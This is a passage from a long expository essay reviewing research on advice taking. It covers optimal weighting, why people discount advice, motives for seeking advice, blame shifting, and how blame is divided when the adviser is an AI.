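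A plain average would have given 11.2, and the judge would not have needed any opinion about the adviser. Bednarik and Schultze find that averaging beats imperfect weighting only if the difference in accuracy is small or hard to detect. If the judge's spread is 50% larger than the adviser's, weighting is better than averaging even if she misjudges the ratio of the two variances by 50% in either direction. The analysis assumes that the estimates are independent and unbiased, which favours weighting and averaging over choosing one of them. If the estimates in the example above had a correlation of 0.5, a judge who used Bednarik and Schultze's formula would move 80% of the way towards the advice and do slightly worse than one who adopted it completely.

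### Why 50% is right only for equals

Many discussions of advice treat a weight of 0.5 as rational, and it is when the judge and adviser are equally accurate. If *s* and *a* are the same, the formula gives 0.5 for any correlation below 1, although correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. Two equally accurate people with independent errors can cut their typical error by 29% by averaging, but by only 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A weight of 0.5 also makes sense when the judge and adviser come from the same population and the judge has no valid information about which of them is better, as in Yaniv's experiment with K.

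Outside these conditions, the rule is not generally the best one. Jaquiery, in the thesis chapter *Context of advice*, points to an experiment in which the advice came from a random number generator and so deserved no weight, and to the many experiments with expert advisers, where even a judge who gives the advice equal weight is discounting it. If the judge's spread is 20, the adviser's is 10 and their errors are independent, the advice deserves a weight of 0.8, well above 0.5. If the adviser's spread is instead about 1.5 times the judge's, a weight of 0.30 is right, even though it looks like stubbornness.

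An observed weight on advice below 0.5 is evidence of egocentric discounting only if the adviser is at least as accurate as the judge. Jaquiery notes that many researchers neither calculate the weight the advice deserved nor report enough for a reader to calculate it.

Even in a group of equals, giving advice a weight of 0.5 can be right for the group but wrong for individual members. Suppose a class has some strong history students, whose errors have a spread of 10, and some weak ones, whose errors have a spread of 20. If a strong student and a weak one exchange estimates and each gives the other's a weight of 0.5, both have a typical error of 11.2. The weak student improves a lot, but the strong one would have done better to ignore the advice. If the strong student instead gives the advice 0.2 and the weak one gives it 0.8, both have a typical error of 8.9. But they have to know which of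 them is stronger, and a weak student who thinks she is the strong one will give 0.2 to advice that deserves 0.8.

### When the judge knows something the adviser doesn't

A judge who knows things the adviser doesn't will make different mistakes, so her opinion can deserve some weight even if the adviser is much more accurate. For example, if her errors are typically twice as large as the adviser's, her opinion should get a fifth of the weight when their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and none when *r* is 0.5.

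Her knowledge may also be confined to certain questions. Suppose the judge usually has a spread of 20 and the adviser one of 10, but on one question in five she knows a relevant fact that reduces her spread to 5. With independent errors, the advice deserves a weight of 0.8 on the ordinary questions and only 0.2 on the special ones. If she gives it 0.8 throughout, her typical error on the special questions is 8.1, compared with 5 if she had ignored the advice. To avoid this, she needs to know which questions she has an advantage on, which is harder than knowing how good she is on average.

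Yaniv and Milyavsky observe that people can see the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's, so a judge will nearly always seem to know something that the adviser doesn't. That knowledge gives her an advantage only if the adviser's estimate doesn't already take it into account.

Sometimes the best final estimate lies outside the range between a person's first estimate and the advice. Suppose a driver expects a journey to take 90 minutes, 50 for the drive and 40 for a detour round a closed bridge. A friend who knows the road well, but hasn't heard about the bridge, says 60. If the driver trusts the friend about the road, the best answer is 60 plus 40, or 100 minutes. The driver has moved away from the advice, giving it a weight of −0.33, although the new estimate uses everything the friend knew. A researcher who saw only the three numbers might conclude that the driver had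 rejected the advice, or might record the weight as 0. To combine the estimates this way, the driver has to know what the friend's 60 minutes includes, which a number alone on a screen doesn't show.

A judge can't blend two opinions on a yes-or-no question and has to choose one, but private knowledge still matters. The landlord from the earlier example disagrees with her adviser about 30 warning letters and is wrong about 18 of them. If she can't tell the cases apart, she should follow the adviser on all 30, which gives 18 right answers against 12 if she follows her own opinion. But suppose 10 of the letters concern tenants she has spoken to recently, and she is right about 8 of those and only 4 of the other 20. If she keeps her own answers for the 10 and takes the adviser's for the rest, she gets 24 right.

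## How much weight people give advice, and why it is usually less

In experiments, judges move on average about two fifths of the way towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 measurements from 129 independent datasets in 53 articles, covering 17,296 people. The mean weight of advice was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42.

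The interval is narrow because it describes the uncertainty in the mean, not the range of results. Individual datasets run from 0.11, in a German experiment on calories, to 0.75, in a study where German children, whose average age was under five, had to say how much to feed some animals. The variances Bailey and colleagues report imply that the true average is between 0.07 and 0.71 in about 95% of experimental conditions. Chance in the choice of participants accounts for only 0.16% of the total variance, and the rest comes from differences between conditions and between studies.

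A weight of 0.39 does little harm if judge and adviser are equals. When their errors are independent and equally large, a judge who always moves 39% of the way toward the advice has a typical error only 2% larger than one who moves halfway. At a weight of 0.24, which some experiments find, the typical error is 13% larger. Discounting increases error much more when the adviser is better than the judge, so it matters how much people adjust the weight to the adviser's quality.

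### What raises and lowers the average

Bailey and colleagues sorted the measurements by what the experimenters had told judges about the adviser. Calling the adviser a novice suggested low quality, and saying only that the advice came from another participant counted as neutral. Descriptions that suggested high quality included calling the adviser an expert or explaining that the advice was the average of many people's estimates. The right-hand column of the table shows the weights after a statistical correction for studies that may be missing from the literature.

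| What the judge heard about the adviser | Mean weight of advice | Corrected weight, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested low quality | 32% | 29% (22% to 36%) |
| Neutral | 37% | 36% (33% to 39%) |
| Suggested high quality | 48% | 41% (36% to 47%) |

Bailey and colleagues note that 48% is close to the 50% that many researchers treat as rational, so discounting may be less pervasive than the literature suggests. They also acknowledge that good advice may deserve more than half the weight, which is the stronger point. If an expert's errors have half the spread of the judge's and the two are independent, the best weight for the advice is 80%. A judge who gives it 48% has a typical error 28% larger than it would be at the best weight.

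The meta-analysis can't show how good the experts really were. Bailey and colleagues could classify the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the measurements, so they left it out of the model that tested several influences together. In their discussion, they still conclude that only the perceived accuracy of advisers, and not the actual accuracy of the advice, had an effect of its own, a claim their model couldn't have tested.

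Bailey and colleagues are also inconsistent about poor advisers. In the same model, judges gave significantly less weight to low-quality advisers than to neutral ones (p = 0.037), but in the discussion they write that the two weights, 32% and 37%, did not differ. They then argue that judges treat an unknown adviser like a bad one because the risk of bad advice matters more to judges than the chance of good advice. The data are consistent with a small difference that is hard to detect, since only 38 of the 346 measurements involved low-quality advisers. The evidence for a gap between neutral and high-quality advisers is much stronger (p < 0.001).

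When judges knew nothing useful about the adviser, the kind of question also mattered. They moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts or ratings of a service. This difference fits the idea that people listen more when they feel ignorant, or when they think the right answer to a matter of opinion is whatever most people think. It fits less well with the idea that people take advice only to be more accurate, since they would then have less to gain where no answer is correct. However, the comparison is between different experiments, which also differ in other ways.

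Age, gender and the individualism of the judge's country made no detectable difference. The age result covers mostly young and middle-aged adults, because only two of the articles studied people under 18 and only one studied people over 65.

Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, doubt the result for culture because the pooled experiments differed in difficulty, incentives and much else, and this noise could hide a real difference between countries. In the only published direct comparison they knew of, Japanese students followed advice more than French students did. But the questions included the completion date of the Empire State Building and the year Marilyn Monroe died, and the Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate. People rely more on advice when a task is hard, so difficulty may explain the difference.

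Schultze and Chen therefore designed a task that needs no local knowledge. Participants play a meteorologist who estimates a region's annual rainfall from a few imperfect measurements, then sees the estimate of a colleague with different measurements. The 142 Chinese students gave the advice a weight of 0.44, and the 149 German students gave it 0.37. The German students most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese students most often averaged it with their own estimate. This suggests that the meta-analysis missed something, but the study compared only two groups of students, and the Chinese group was about five years younger.

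Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias that would understate discounting. The missing studies appear to be ones with low weights, so the true mean is probably a little below 0.39. Counting negative weights as 0 also raises the average.

The 129 datasets come from database searches in February 2020 and a citation follow-up that ended a year later, so they predate the wide use of chatbots. The judge received the advice through a computer in 111 of them and met the adviser face to face in only two. Newer experiments give similar averages. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, participants estimated percentages, saw a peer's estimate and moved an average of 37% of the way towards it. They moved further when they were unsure and when the peer was confident. About half the remaining variation came from stable differences between people, so the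 average is a poor guide to any one person.

### Advice that is far from the judge's own opinion

Judges tend to give less weight to advice that differs greatly from their own answer. In Yaniv's experiments with tailored advice, students gave the advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. When Yaniv and Milyavsky showed people several opinions at once, people gave most weight to opinions near their own and little to distant ones.

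Statisticians also trim extreme values, but they drop the ones furthest from the rest of the group, which may include the judge's own. Suppose the student who dated the Suez Canal to 1905 sees five other estimates: 1862, 1866, 1871, 1874 and 1901. If she averages her estimate with only the nearest one, she gets 1903, 34 years too late. If she instead drops the earliest and latest of the six, 1862 and her own 1905, the other four average 1878, nine years too late.

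Schultze and colleagues found that people also give little weight to advice that is very close to their own initial estimate, so the weight is highest when the advice is a moderate distance from it. Schultze and Chen found the same pattern in the rainfall task, even when they left out trials in which the judge or the adviser had no measurements and could only guess.

Distance from the judge's own estimate is, by itself, a poor reason to discount advice. If judge and adviser both make unbiased errors that follow a bell curve, the best weight is the same at every distance. A judge who gives distant advice less weight therefore underuses it on the questions where the two disagree most, which are the ones where combining their answers can help most. Distance does become informative if some answers are wildly wrong because someone misread the question, made a typing error or lied. But a large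 gap shows only that one of the two answers is probably wildly wrong, and the judge tends to assume that it is the adviser's.

### Anchoring on the first answer

One explanation for discounting is *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they already have in mind and adjust it too little. On this account, a judge can discount advice without distrusting the adviser. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring among several mechanisms that may operate together.

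If anchoring causes people to discount advice, they should stop discounting it when they have no first answer of their own. Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel tested this by preventing some judges from forming an opinion before they saw other people's estimates. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that these judges used the estimates in a largely unbiased way. Anchoring predicts this result, but so does any theory in which people favour an opinion because it is theirs.

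Other evidence counts against anchoring. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, point to experiments in which judges received the advice before they saw the question and still discounted it. Those judges had no first answer to anchor on. They could, however, form an opinion once they saw the question, which may be why the result differs from Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's. Wang and Du add that anchoring, in which people start to adjust from their first answer but stop too soon, doesn't seem to describe judges who ignore the advice or adopt it outright. Trouche and colleagues note that anchoring effects are usually short-lived, while judges discount advice even with several other tasks in between.

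### Knowing one's own reasons

Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. For example, a student who dated the canal to 1905 may remember connecting it with her great-grandfather's voyage to India, but she sees only adviser K's date, 1830, and not the reasons for it.

Trouche and colleagues separate two versions of this idea. In the rational version, the judge relies on the evidence that led to her answer, so it is sensible for her to give less weight to advice that comes as a number without reasons. In the biased version, she looks for reasons to support whatever she has already said. The rational version implies that judges should discount advice less if they lose access to their evidence. Jack Soll and Albert Mannes tested this by having judges revise estimates with and without the cues they had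 used for their first answers. Removing the cues did not change how much the judges discounted advice.

Trouche and colleagues asked American participants recruited online to estimate life expectancy in eight countries on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then saw each question again, with their own first answer and one that supposedly came from another participant. On one question in the first experiment, both labels were false. The "other participant's answer" was the judge's own, and the number labelled as the judge's was arbitrary. If judges relied on the reasons behind their real answer, they should have preferred it even when it looked like advice. The 76 people who didn't notice the switch gave their real answer a weight of 0.39, so they leaned towards a number they had never chosen. On the ordinary questions, they gave advice a weight of 0.23.

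The weight of 0.39 is still higher than 0.23, so judges may have half-recognised their own answer or remembered a reason for it. Trouche and colleagues suspected that the answer seemed more plausible only because it was familiar. In the next experiment they swapped a judge's answers to two questions, so that both numbers the judge saw were familiar. Someone who had said 84 for one country and 67 for another would see 67 as her own answer for the first country and 84 as a stranger's. Judges gave the disguised answer a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.20 for real advice. In a third experiment they changed both numbers by one year to make them equally unfamiliar, and the weights were 0.29 and 0.17.

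Trouche and colleagues tested the biased version in their fourth experiment by asking participants to answer as quickly as possible, since inventing reasons takes time. Discounting was just as strong, with weights of 0.22 for the disguised answer and 0.16 for real advice. But this was a weak test, because participants took 5.4 seconds per question instead of 6.3 and may still have had time to think of a reason.

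These experiments rule out the idea that judges re-examine their original evidence and find it better than the adviser's. But judges might still assume they had good grounds for a number labelled "your answer", even if they can't remember them, as people may do with a figure in their old notes. Trouche and colleagues also excluded the 16% to 32% of participants who said they had noticed the manipulation. This group probably included the people who remembered their own answers most clearly, who should have been the least likely to rely on the label.

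### Overrating oneself

A judge who thinks she is more accurate than the adviser will naturally give the advice less than half the weight. Soll and Mannes asked judges to estimate basketball teams' points per game from other statistics and to rate both their own ability and the adviser's. The judges consistently overrated themselves relative to the adviser, but this explained only part of the discounting, which remained after Soll and Mannes controlled for it statistically.

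Wang and Du argue that people discount advice because they are confident in their own judgment and also lack trust in the advice. They asked 50 students in China to estimate the number of coins in photographs of a glass, then showed them an adviser's estimates. On average, the students gave the advice a weight of 0.24. They gave it less weight if they were more confident in their own estimates and more if they trusted it, and their ratings of confidence and trust together accounted for half of the variation in weight between students. In a second study, blurred photographs lowered the students' confidence and raised the weight they gave advice from 0.36 to 0.45. In a third, students gave a weight of 0.51 to an adviser whom the researchers called trained and 0.20 to one they called untrained.

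Wang and Du describe the students in the first study as very confident, but their average rating was 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6, just above the midpoint. The students also rated their trust after using or ignoring the advice, so some may have given a low rating to justify ignoring it. Saying that people discount advice because they trust themselves more than others also nearly restates the finding. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) say in *Social information use and social information waste* that the question is why people don't trust others as much as they should.

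People discount advice even when given accurate information about their own and the adviser's abilities, so inflated self-assessment can't be the whole explanation. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* describes experiments that gave participants feedback after every trial and, in one experiment, told them how they and the adviser compared. Participants adjusted sensibly to better and worse advisers but still favoured themselves, and on average they missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from the advice.

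### Caution towards strangers

The remaining explanation is that discounting is a sensible habit. Other people have their own interests, they may not have tried very hard, and the listener may misunderstand them. In Trouche and colleagues' version, *vigilant conservatism*, people have evolved to favour their own beliefs over what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, such as evidence of expertise or a good argument. This fits the label-switching results, because someone with this habit tends to favour whichever opinion appears to be their own, even without a particular reason for holding it.

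The case for caution is most persuasive when it includes caution about the experimenter. Participants don't know the experimenter and have only that person's word that the advice is genuine. Outside the laboratory, people who believe whatever strangers tell them can lose much more than a small bonus. Experimenters may also deceive participants. Trouche and colleagues told participants that they were seeing their own earlier answers when they weren't, so a participant who distrusted this claim would have been right.

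Jaquiery used simulations to test whether such a habit could evolve. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, another chapter of his thesis, 1,000 simulated agents each made 60 estimates and combined each one with another agent's advice. Agents inherited the weight they gave their own opinions, and more accurate agents had more offspring. When every agent was honest, the population settled at equal weights. But when between 0.6% and 0.9% of the advice was deliberately and badly wrong, agents evolved to give their own opinions a weight of 70% to 80%, which matches many laboratory results. Advice with about 30% more noise than the agents' own estimates had the same effect. Discounting also emerged among honest and equally able agents if some expressed confidence more strongly than others, because listeners sometimes misread how sure an adviser was.

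The simulations are better evidence that caution can spread than of how much caution is justified. Jaquiery's misleading advice has an average squared error about 15 times that of honest advice. When 0.9% of advice is misleading, the adviser's overall average squared error rises by an eighth, which lowers the best weight on advice only from 0.50 to 0.47. About one piece of advice in ten would have to be misleading for the best weight to be 0.30. Jaquiery scored his agents on absolute error, which makes the gap between 0.47 and 0.30 harder to explain because absolute error penalises rare large mistakes less than squared error does. Similarly, if judge and adviser are otherwise equally skilled, 30% more noise in the advice would justify a weight of 0.37, not 0.20 to 0.30.

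People give advice less weight when the adviser might be trying to deceive them, even if they rate the advice itself as honest. In two experiments in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery's participants dated historical events with help from advisers who differed only in their descriptions. Some were described as doing their best to help, and others as people who might sometimes try to mislead. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before using it. In the first experiment, 17 participants gave advice they had rated as honest a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trustworthy adviser and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. In the second, with 46 participants and a new adviser on every question, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44.

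The same experiments help to explain why people discount advice that is far from their own answer. Participants moved almost all the way to honest-looking advice from the trustworthy adviser, however far it was from their own answer. When the suspect adviser disagreed strongly with them, they often concluded that the advice was deceptive and kept their first answer. So suspicion causes at least some of this discounting, although the samples are small.

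Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, tested advice-taking with a real conflict of interest. Two players answered the same questions one after the other, and the second saw either the first player's advice or, by "spying", the first player's actual answer. When the players competed, the advice was the least honest and the first player's information had the least influence. Second players who could choose between advice and spying preferred to spy. Their caution was justified, but this doesn't show whether caution explains discounting when nobody has a reason to lie.

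### Whether discounting is a mistake

Morin and colleagues argue that people usually give advice less weight than it deserves. The opinions of two people drawn at random from the same group deserve equal weight, even when one of those people is the decision-maker. They reviewed five kinds of experiments from psychology, economics and research on cultural evolution, and found 45 studies in which people clearly underused information from others and four in which they overused it. General stubbornness isn't the cause, because people revise their opinions efficiently when the new evidence doesn't come from another person. Paying people for accuracy reduces discounting but doesn't remove it.

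Morin and colleagues' rule applies only when there is no suspicion of deception or garbled communication. Defenders of caution argue that participants are hardly ever free of such suspicion. One way to settle the matter is to use an adviser that can't have bad motives, as Schultze and Chen did in the rainfall task. They told 83 German students that the colleague advising them was a computer simulation that used its measurements as an average participant would. Its measurements were as precise as the students', and the students knew how many each side had. This also removes most of the difference between the students' access to their own reasons and to the colleague's, because they could work out how the colleague had arrived at its estimate.

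When both sides had the same number of measurements, the best weight for the advice was 0.50, and the students gave it 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.46. When the students had no measurements and the colleague had at least one, the students should have adopted the advice, but they moved only 89% of the way to it. Some of that shortfall comes from counting weights above 1 as 1. When only the colleague had no measurements, the advice was a random number and should have received no weight, but the students gave it 0.08. A purely cautious judge would have ignored it, so caution can't explain everything the students did. Part of the pattern looks more like a reluctance to give advice either no weight or full weight.

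Defenders of the caution view can reply that a lifelong habit of discounting advice doesn't stop because an experimenter says there is no risk. Jaquiery makes this argument with the idea of a *hyper-prior*, an expectation so general that experience within one experiment doesn't alter it. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can then explain both why people discount less when the adviser is trustworthy and why they keep discounting when there is no risk. Jaquiery's simulations suggest that discounting should shrink once a judge learns how an adviser uses confidence, but the two experiments he ran to test this found no such effect. He suspects that the design was at fault.

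Another evolutionary explanation doesn't involve deception. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* presents a model in which people who learn from others need a variety of independent opinions. In this model, people who stick to their own views are less accurate but gain influence because others listen to them, so discounting advice can benefit them. Discounting would still be a mistake in the laboratory for participants rewarded only for accuracy, because they get no such benefit.

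The two sides are partly answering different questions. A habit of discounting may serve someone well over a lifetime of dealing with strangers and still give the wrong weight in a particular case. Schultze and Chen's results give a rough idea of how much discounting is left when the usual justifications for it are removed. With a harmless adviser whose information was known to be as good as the judge's, German students fell short of the best weight by 0.06 in the computer version of the task and by 0.12 in a later paper version. With an anonymous stranger and no explanation, the students in Wang and Du's first study and the participants in Trouche's experiments gave the advice a weight of 0.16 to 0.24, which is at least 0.26 too low if judge and adviser were equally good. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different tasks in different countries, but it suggests that much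 of the discounting in a typical experiment depends on what the judge doesn't know about the adviser.

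## Deciding whether to ask for advice: accuracy, shared responsibility and blame

In most of the experiments so far, judges received advice whether or not they wanted it. The landlord with the late tenants has to decide whether to ask. She might want a better answer, but she might also want someone to share a decision that worries her, or someone to blame if a tenant complains. Any of these motives can lead her to ask the same adviser the same question, so experimenters separate them by changing one circumstance at a time, such as how unsure the judge is or whether anyone can punish her.

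### Asking to get the answer right

In *Seeking advice*, Hütter and Ache (2016) let judges choose how much advice to draw. German students estimated the calories in a serving of each of 20 dishes and then saw one estimate that supposedly came from an earlier participant. They could draw more estimates, up to 20 per dish, before giving a final answer. The extra advice was free, and each final answer within 10% of the true value earned ten cents.

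The experimenters made the first piece of advice either close to the student's own estimate or far from it. They reasoned that a judge who wants information should ask for more after distant advice, which probably rests on something she hasn't considered, while a judge who wants reassurance should ask for more after close advice. In one experiment, where all the later estimates resembled the first, 44 students drew an average of 8.8 estimates when the advice was distant and 7.3 when it was close. In another, with 58 students, only the first estimate differed between the two conditions, and the rest came at random from a realistic spread of answers. Those students drew an average of 10.7 estimates when the first was distant and 9.8 when it was close.

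Hütter and Ache take this as evidence for the accuracy motive, but someone who wants reassurance may also respond to disagreement by drawing more advice until somebody agrees with her. In the second experiment that would usually have worked, since the student's own estimate lay within the range of the advice on almost 80% of trials. Reassurance is a harder explanation to support in the first experiment, because students who met disagreement kept meeting it and still drew more advice. In both experiments, students also moved further towards the advice when they had drawn more of it, and someone looking only for support would have no reason to do that.

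The students still moved far too little toward the advice. A judge who trusts eight other estimates as much as her own should give their average eight ninths of the weight, or 0.89. In the experiment with consistent advice, students drew about eight estimates but gave their average a weight of only 0.40 when it was far from their own estimate and 0.14 when it was close.

### Paying for advice

A judge who asks for advice to be more accurate should care how good the adviser is. Clients who can't check the advice may rate an adviser by how plausible it sounds, which would give advisers who want to be hired again a reason to tell clients what they already believe. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) tested the clients' side of this theory on 307 participants in Toulouse.

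Each participant guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). Its advice on the first ball was free, its advice on a second ball cost 5 points, and a correct guess earned 500. Participants got no feedback on their guesses or the advice until after the second guess, so they had to judge the adviser by whether its first advice was green, the more likely colour.

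With seven green balls, a perfect adviser says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50%. A participant who hears "green" should raise the probability that the adviser is perfect from 50% to 58%, and one who hears "blue" should lower it to 38%. After "blue", the adviser's chance of being right about the second ball is 69%, slightly worse than always guessing green, so the advice isn't worth buying. After "green", it is 79%, and the advice is worth about 46 points.

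Participants bought advice about as often after "blue" as after "green". In the sessions where they had to state how likely the adviser was to be perfect, roughly half gave the same answer after either colour. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22% and 34% bought either all the advice on offer or none. Many of the others repeated what they had done before their last correct guess, although every round brought a new adviser.

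People bought advice slightly more often when they had more reason to be unsure, 55% of the time with six green balls and 49% with seven. But with six green balls the advice was always worth at least 61 points and cost 5, so anyone who cared only about winning would have bought it every time.

Advisers therefore gained no customers by confirming what participants already believed. This may be because people aren't attached to their beliefs about the colour of a ball. Bregolin and colleagues mention a randomised trial by Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun in which people rated financial advice more highly when it matched their own view of the best investment strategy. Advisers may be able to profit from agreeing with clients who are attached to their opinions.

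Price may also affect how people use advice. Francesca Gino reported in 2008 that people gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to free advice. One explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people keep using something they have paid for to avoid feeling that they wasted the money. The Toulouse results show no such general effect. With six green balls, participants followed "green" advice 6 percentage points more often when they had bought it, but "blue" advice 2 points less often. This is a weak test of Gino's claim, because the price was only 1% of the reward and the buyers selected themselves. People who pay for advice usually intend to use it, so a firm that follows expensive consultants isn't necessarily doing so because of their price.

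### Sharing the responsibility

The main evidence for a motive other than accuracy comes from Harvey and Fischer's experiment in *Taking Advice*, which varied the judges' training and the importance of the judgments. Judges took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the size of the gap, as accuracy would require. But experienced judges also took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attribute to a reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share the responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

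Neither finding rules out accuracy as the motive. Advice from a novice deserves some weight if the novice's errors are unrelated to the judge's. The best weight does not depend on how important the question is, because the same blend of two estimates minimizes error whether the stakes are low or high. Judges who double the weight on serious questions may want to share responsibility, or they may have given advice too little weight on trivial questions and made more effort when it mattered. Testing judges with an adviser they know is guessing at random would separate the two explanations, since accuracy could not justify giving such advice more weight when the stakes were high.

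Other work supports the idea that people respond to advice partly as an offer of help. Maxim Milyavsky and Yaniv Gvili argue that decision-makers are more likely to ask for and use information labelled "advice" than the same kind of information labelled "opinions", because advice suggests that the adviser cares about them. The obhdp newsletter summarises their work in *New article in OBHDP* (2024).

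### Shifting the blame

Sharing responsibility for a decision can comfort a person privately, but shifting blame works only if other people accept it. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether they do. Students in Zurich were put into groups of four, each with a first player, a deputy and two receivers. The first player could split 20 points fairly, giving each person 5, or unfairly, giving herself and the deputy 9 each and the receivers 1 each. She could also leave the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

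The table shows the average number of points that receivers took away.

| What happened | From the first player | From the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, deputy chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated, deputy chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| First player chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

First players who delegated avoided more than two thirds of the punishment for the same unfair result. They seem to have expected this, since 20 of 36 first players delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 6 of 35 when receivers could not. Delegating also earned first players the most, because about 40% of deputies chose the unfair split. When another group played ten rounds with changing partners, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and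 receivers did not start punishing it more.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that a person's responsibility depends on how much her action raised the probability of the unfair split. At the rates they observed, that probability was 39% before anyone moved, 40% once the first player had delegated and 100% once the deputy had chosen it. By that measure, the first player would bear about 2% of the responsibility, but she received a quarter of the punishment. Receivers may have blamed her for not guaranteeing a fair split when she could have.

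In another version, the first player could delegate to a die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split with a probability of 40%. When it did, she lost 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 if she had chosen that split herself. Delegating to a device with no intentions still reduced the punishment by about a third. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Lucas Coffman in which a player could keep money directly or take it from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to pass on to the recipient. A fourth player punished the first player less for taking it from the intermediary, even though the recipient got nothing either way and the intermediary had no choice.

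An adviser protects the judge from blame less than a deputy does, because the judge still makes the decision. In *Blame and praise* (2024), five people voted in turn on how to divide money with five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. Recipients mostly responded to how each person had voted and whether the vote had been decisive, and an adviser has no vote. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) describes an oil spill in which one company had made the decisions about a faulty rig and another had installed it. Participants held the first company more responsible. In another experiment, people blamed those who carried out a decision when it ended badly but didn't praise them when it ended well.

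Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that firms may hire management consultants partly to shift blame, since the consultants' advice often leads directly to unpopular decisions. They quote a company that supplies temporary executives to troubled firms and advertises that any resentment will leave with the executives. Both examples are plausible, but the experiment tested only delegation, not advice.

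### Blame when the adviser is an AI

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) finds that people assign almost as much responsibility to an AI adviser as to a human one. The difference should be larger if people think a machine can't be responsible for anything, because an AI adviser would then give a decision-maker no cover. Participants rated how responsibility was divided between a decision-maker and an adviser, with higher scores meaning more for the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. When the advice was unselfish, the scores were 37.5 and 35.0. These gaps are roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 25. Participants also punished decision-makers no less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

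*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a stronger preference for blaming people. Participants blamed a human more than an AI even when both had made the same decision or taken the same action. They also saw the AI's developer as an important cause, which reduced how much causality they attributed to the user. A landlord whose AI gave her bad advice might therefore have little success blaming the AI, but more success blaming its developer.

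*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that employees take more responsibility for a bad outcome when they worked with an AI than when they worked with a colleague. If that is right, consulting an AI would ease the landlord's conscience less than consulting a friend would. That would weaken one of her reasons for asking, even though the advice would be no less accurate.

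### What asking costs

Government Executive's *Asking for Advice at Work Can Make You Seem Intelligent* (2015) describes five experiments by Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer with some 1,500 participants. People hesitated to ask for advice because they expected the question to expose their weaknesses, but those who asked in the right way came across as more competent. The fear is therefore often exaggerated, though a poor question can still leave a poor impression. People may be less afraid to ask an AI because no colleague has to hear the question.

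Someone who wants several opinions might also worry about offending the people she asks. Palmeira and Spassova argue in *Consulting multiple advisors* that advisers generally don't mind, although earlier researchers had warned that advisers become less willing to help if they think the seeker will ignore them in favour of someone else.

The wish to decide for oneself may be a bigger obstacle. In *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) presented everyday dilemmas to 3,517 adults in 12 countries, including two Indigenous communities in the Amazon. In one dilemma, a man has inherited enough money to buy either an orchard or a herd of animals. Participants chose whether they would follow their intuition, think it through alone, take their friends' advice, or ask strangers and follow the most common answer.

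In every country, most people preferred to decide alone, by intuition or private deliberation. In the main round, this share ranged from 69% in China to 87% in Slovakia. Between 9% and 22% chose friends' advice, and between 2% and 12% chose strangers' advice. Participants expected to feel better about themselves if they decided alone, but thought other people in their culture would turn to friends about as often as rely on themselves.

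The main round's wording required anyone who chose friends' advice to accept it even if it went against their own reasoning, which is far more than most people mean by asking a friend. When Grossmann and colleagues dropped that condition in a later round, an estimated 72% still preferred to decide alone, compared with 83% before. The questions were about imaginary people's dilemmas, so the answers show what participants like to think they would do. People may well ask for advice more often in practice.

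Fear for one's reputation explains only part of this preference. Half of the dilemmas pitted the decision-maker's interests against someone else's, for example whether to help a neighbour prepare his field and lose part of one's own harvest. Asking others about such a choice would be embarrassing, and only 8.5% of participants chose advice. The other dilemmas, such as those about the orchard or the herd, carried little risk of embarrassment, but still only 24% chose advice. The remaining reluctance fits a wish for autonomy, though the survey didn't test that explanation directly.

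### Telling a consultation for cover from a consultation for accuracy

These experiments suggest what an observer could look for to tell the motives apart, although none of them asked observers to do so. Suppose a company director consults an outside expert before closing a factory.

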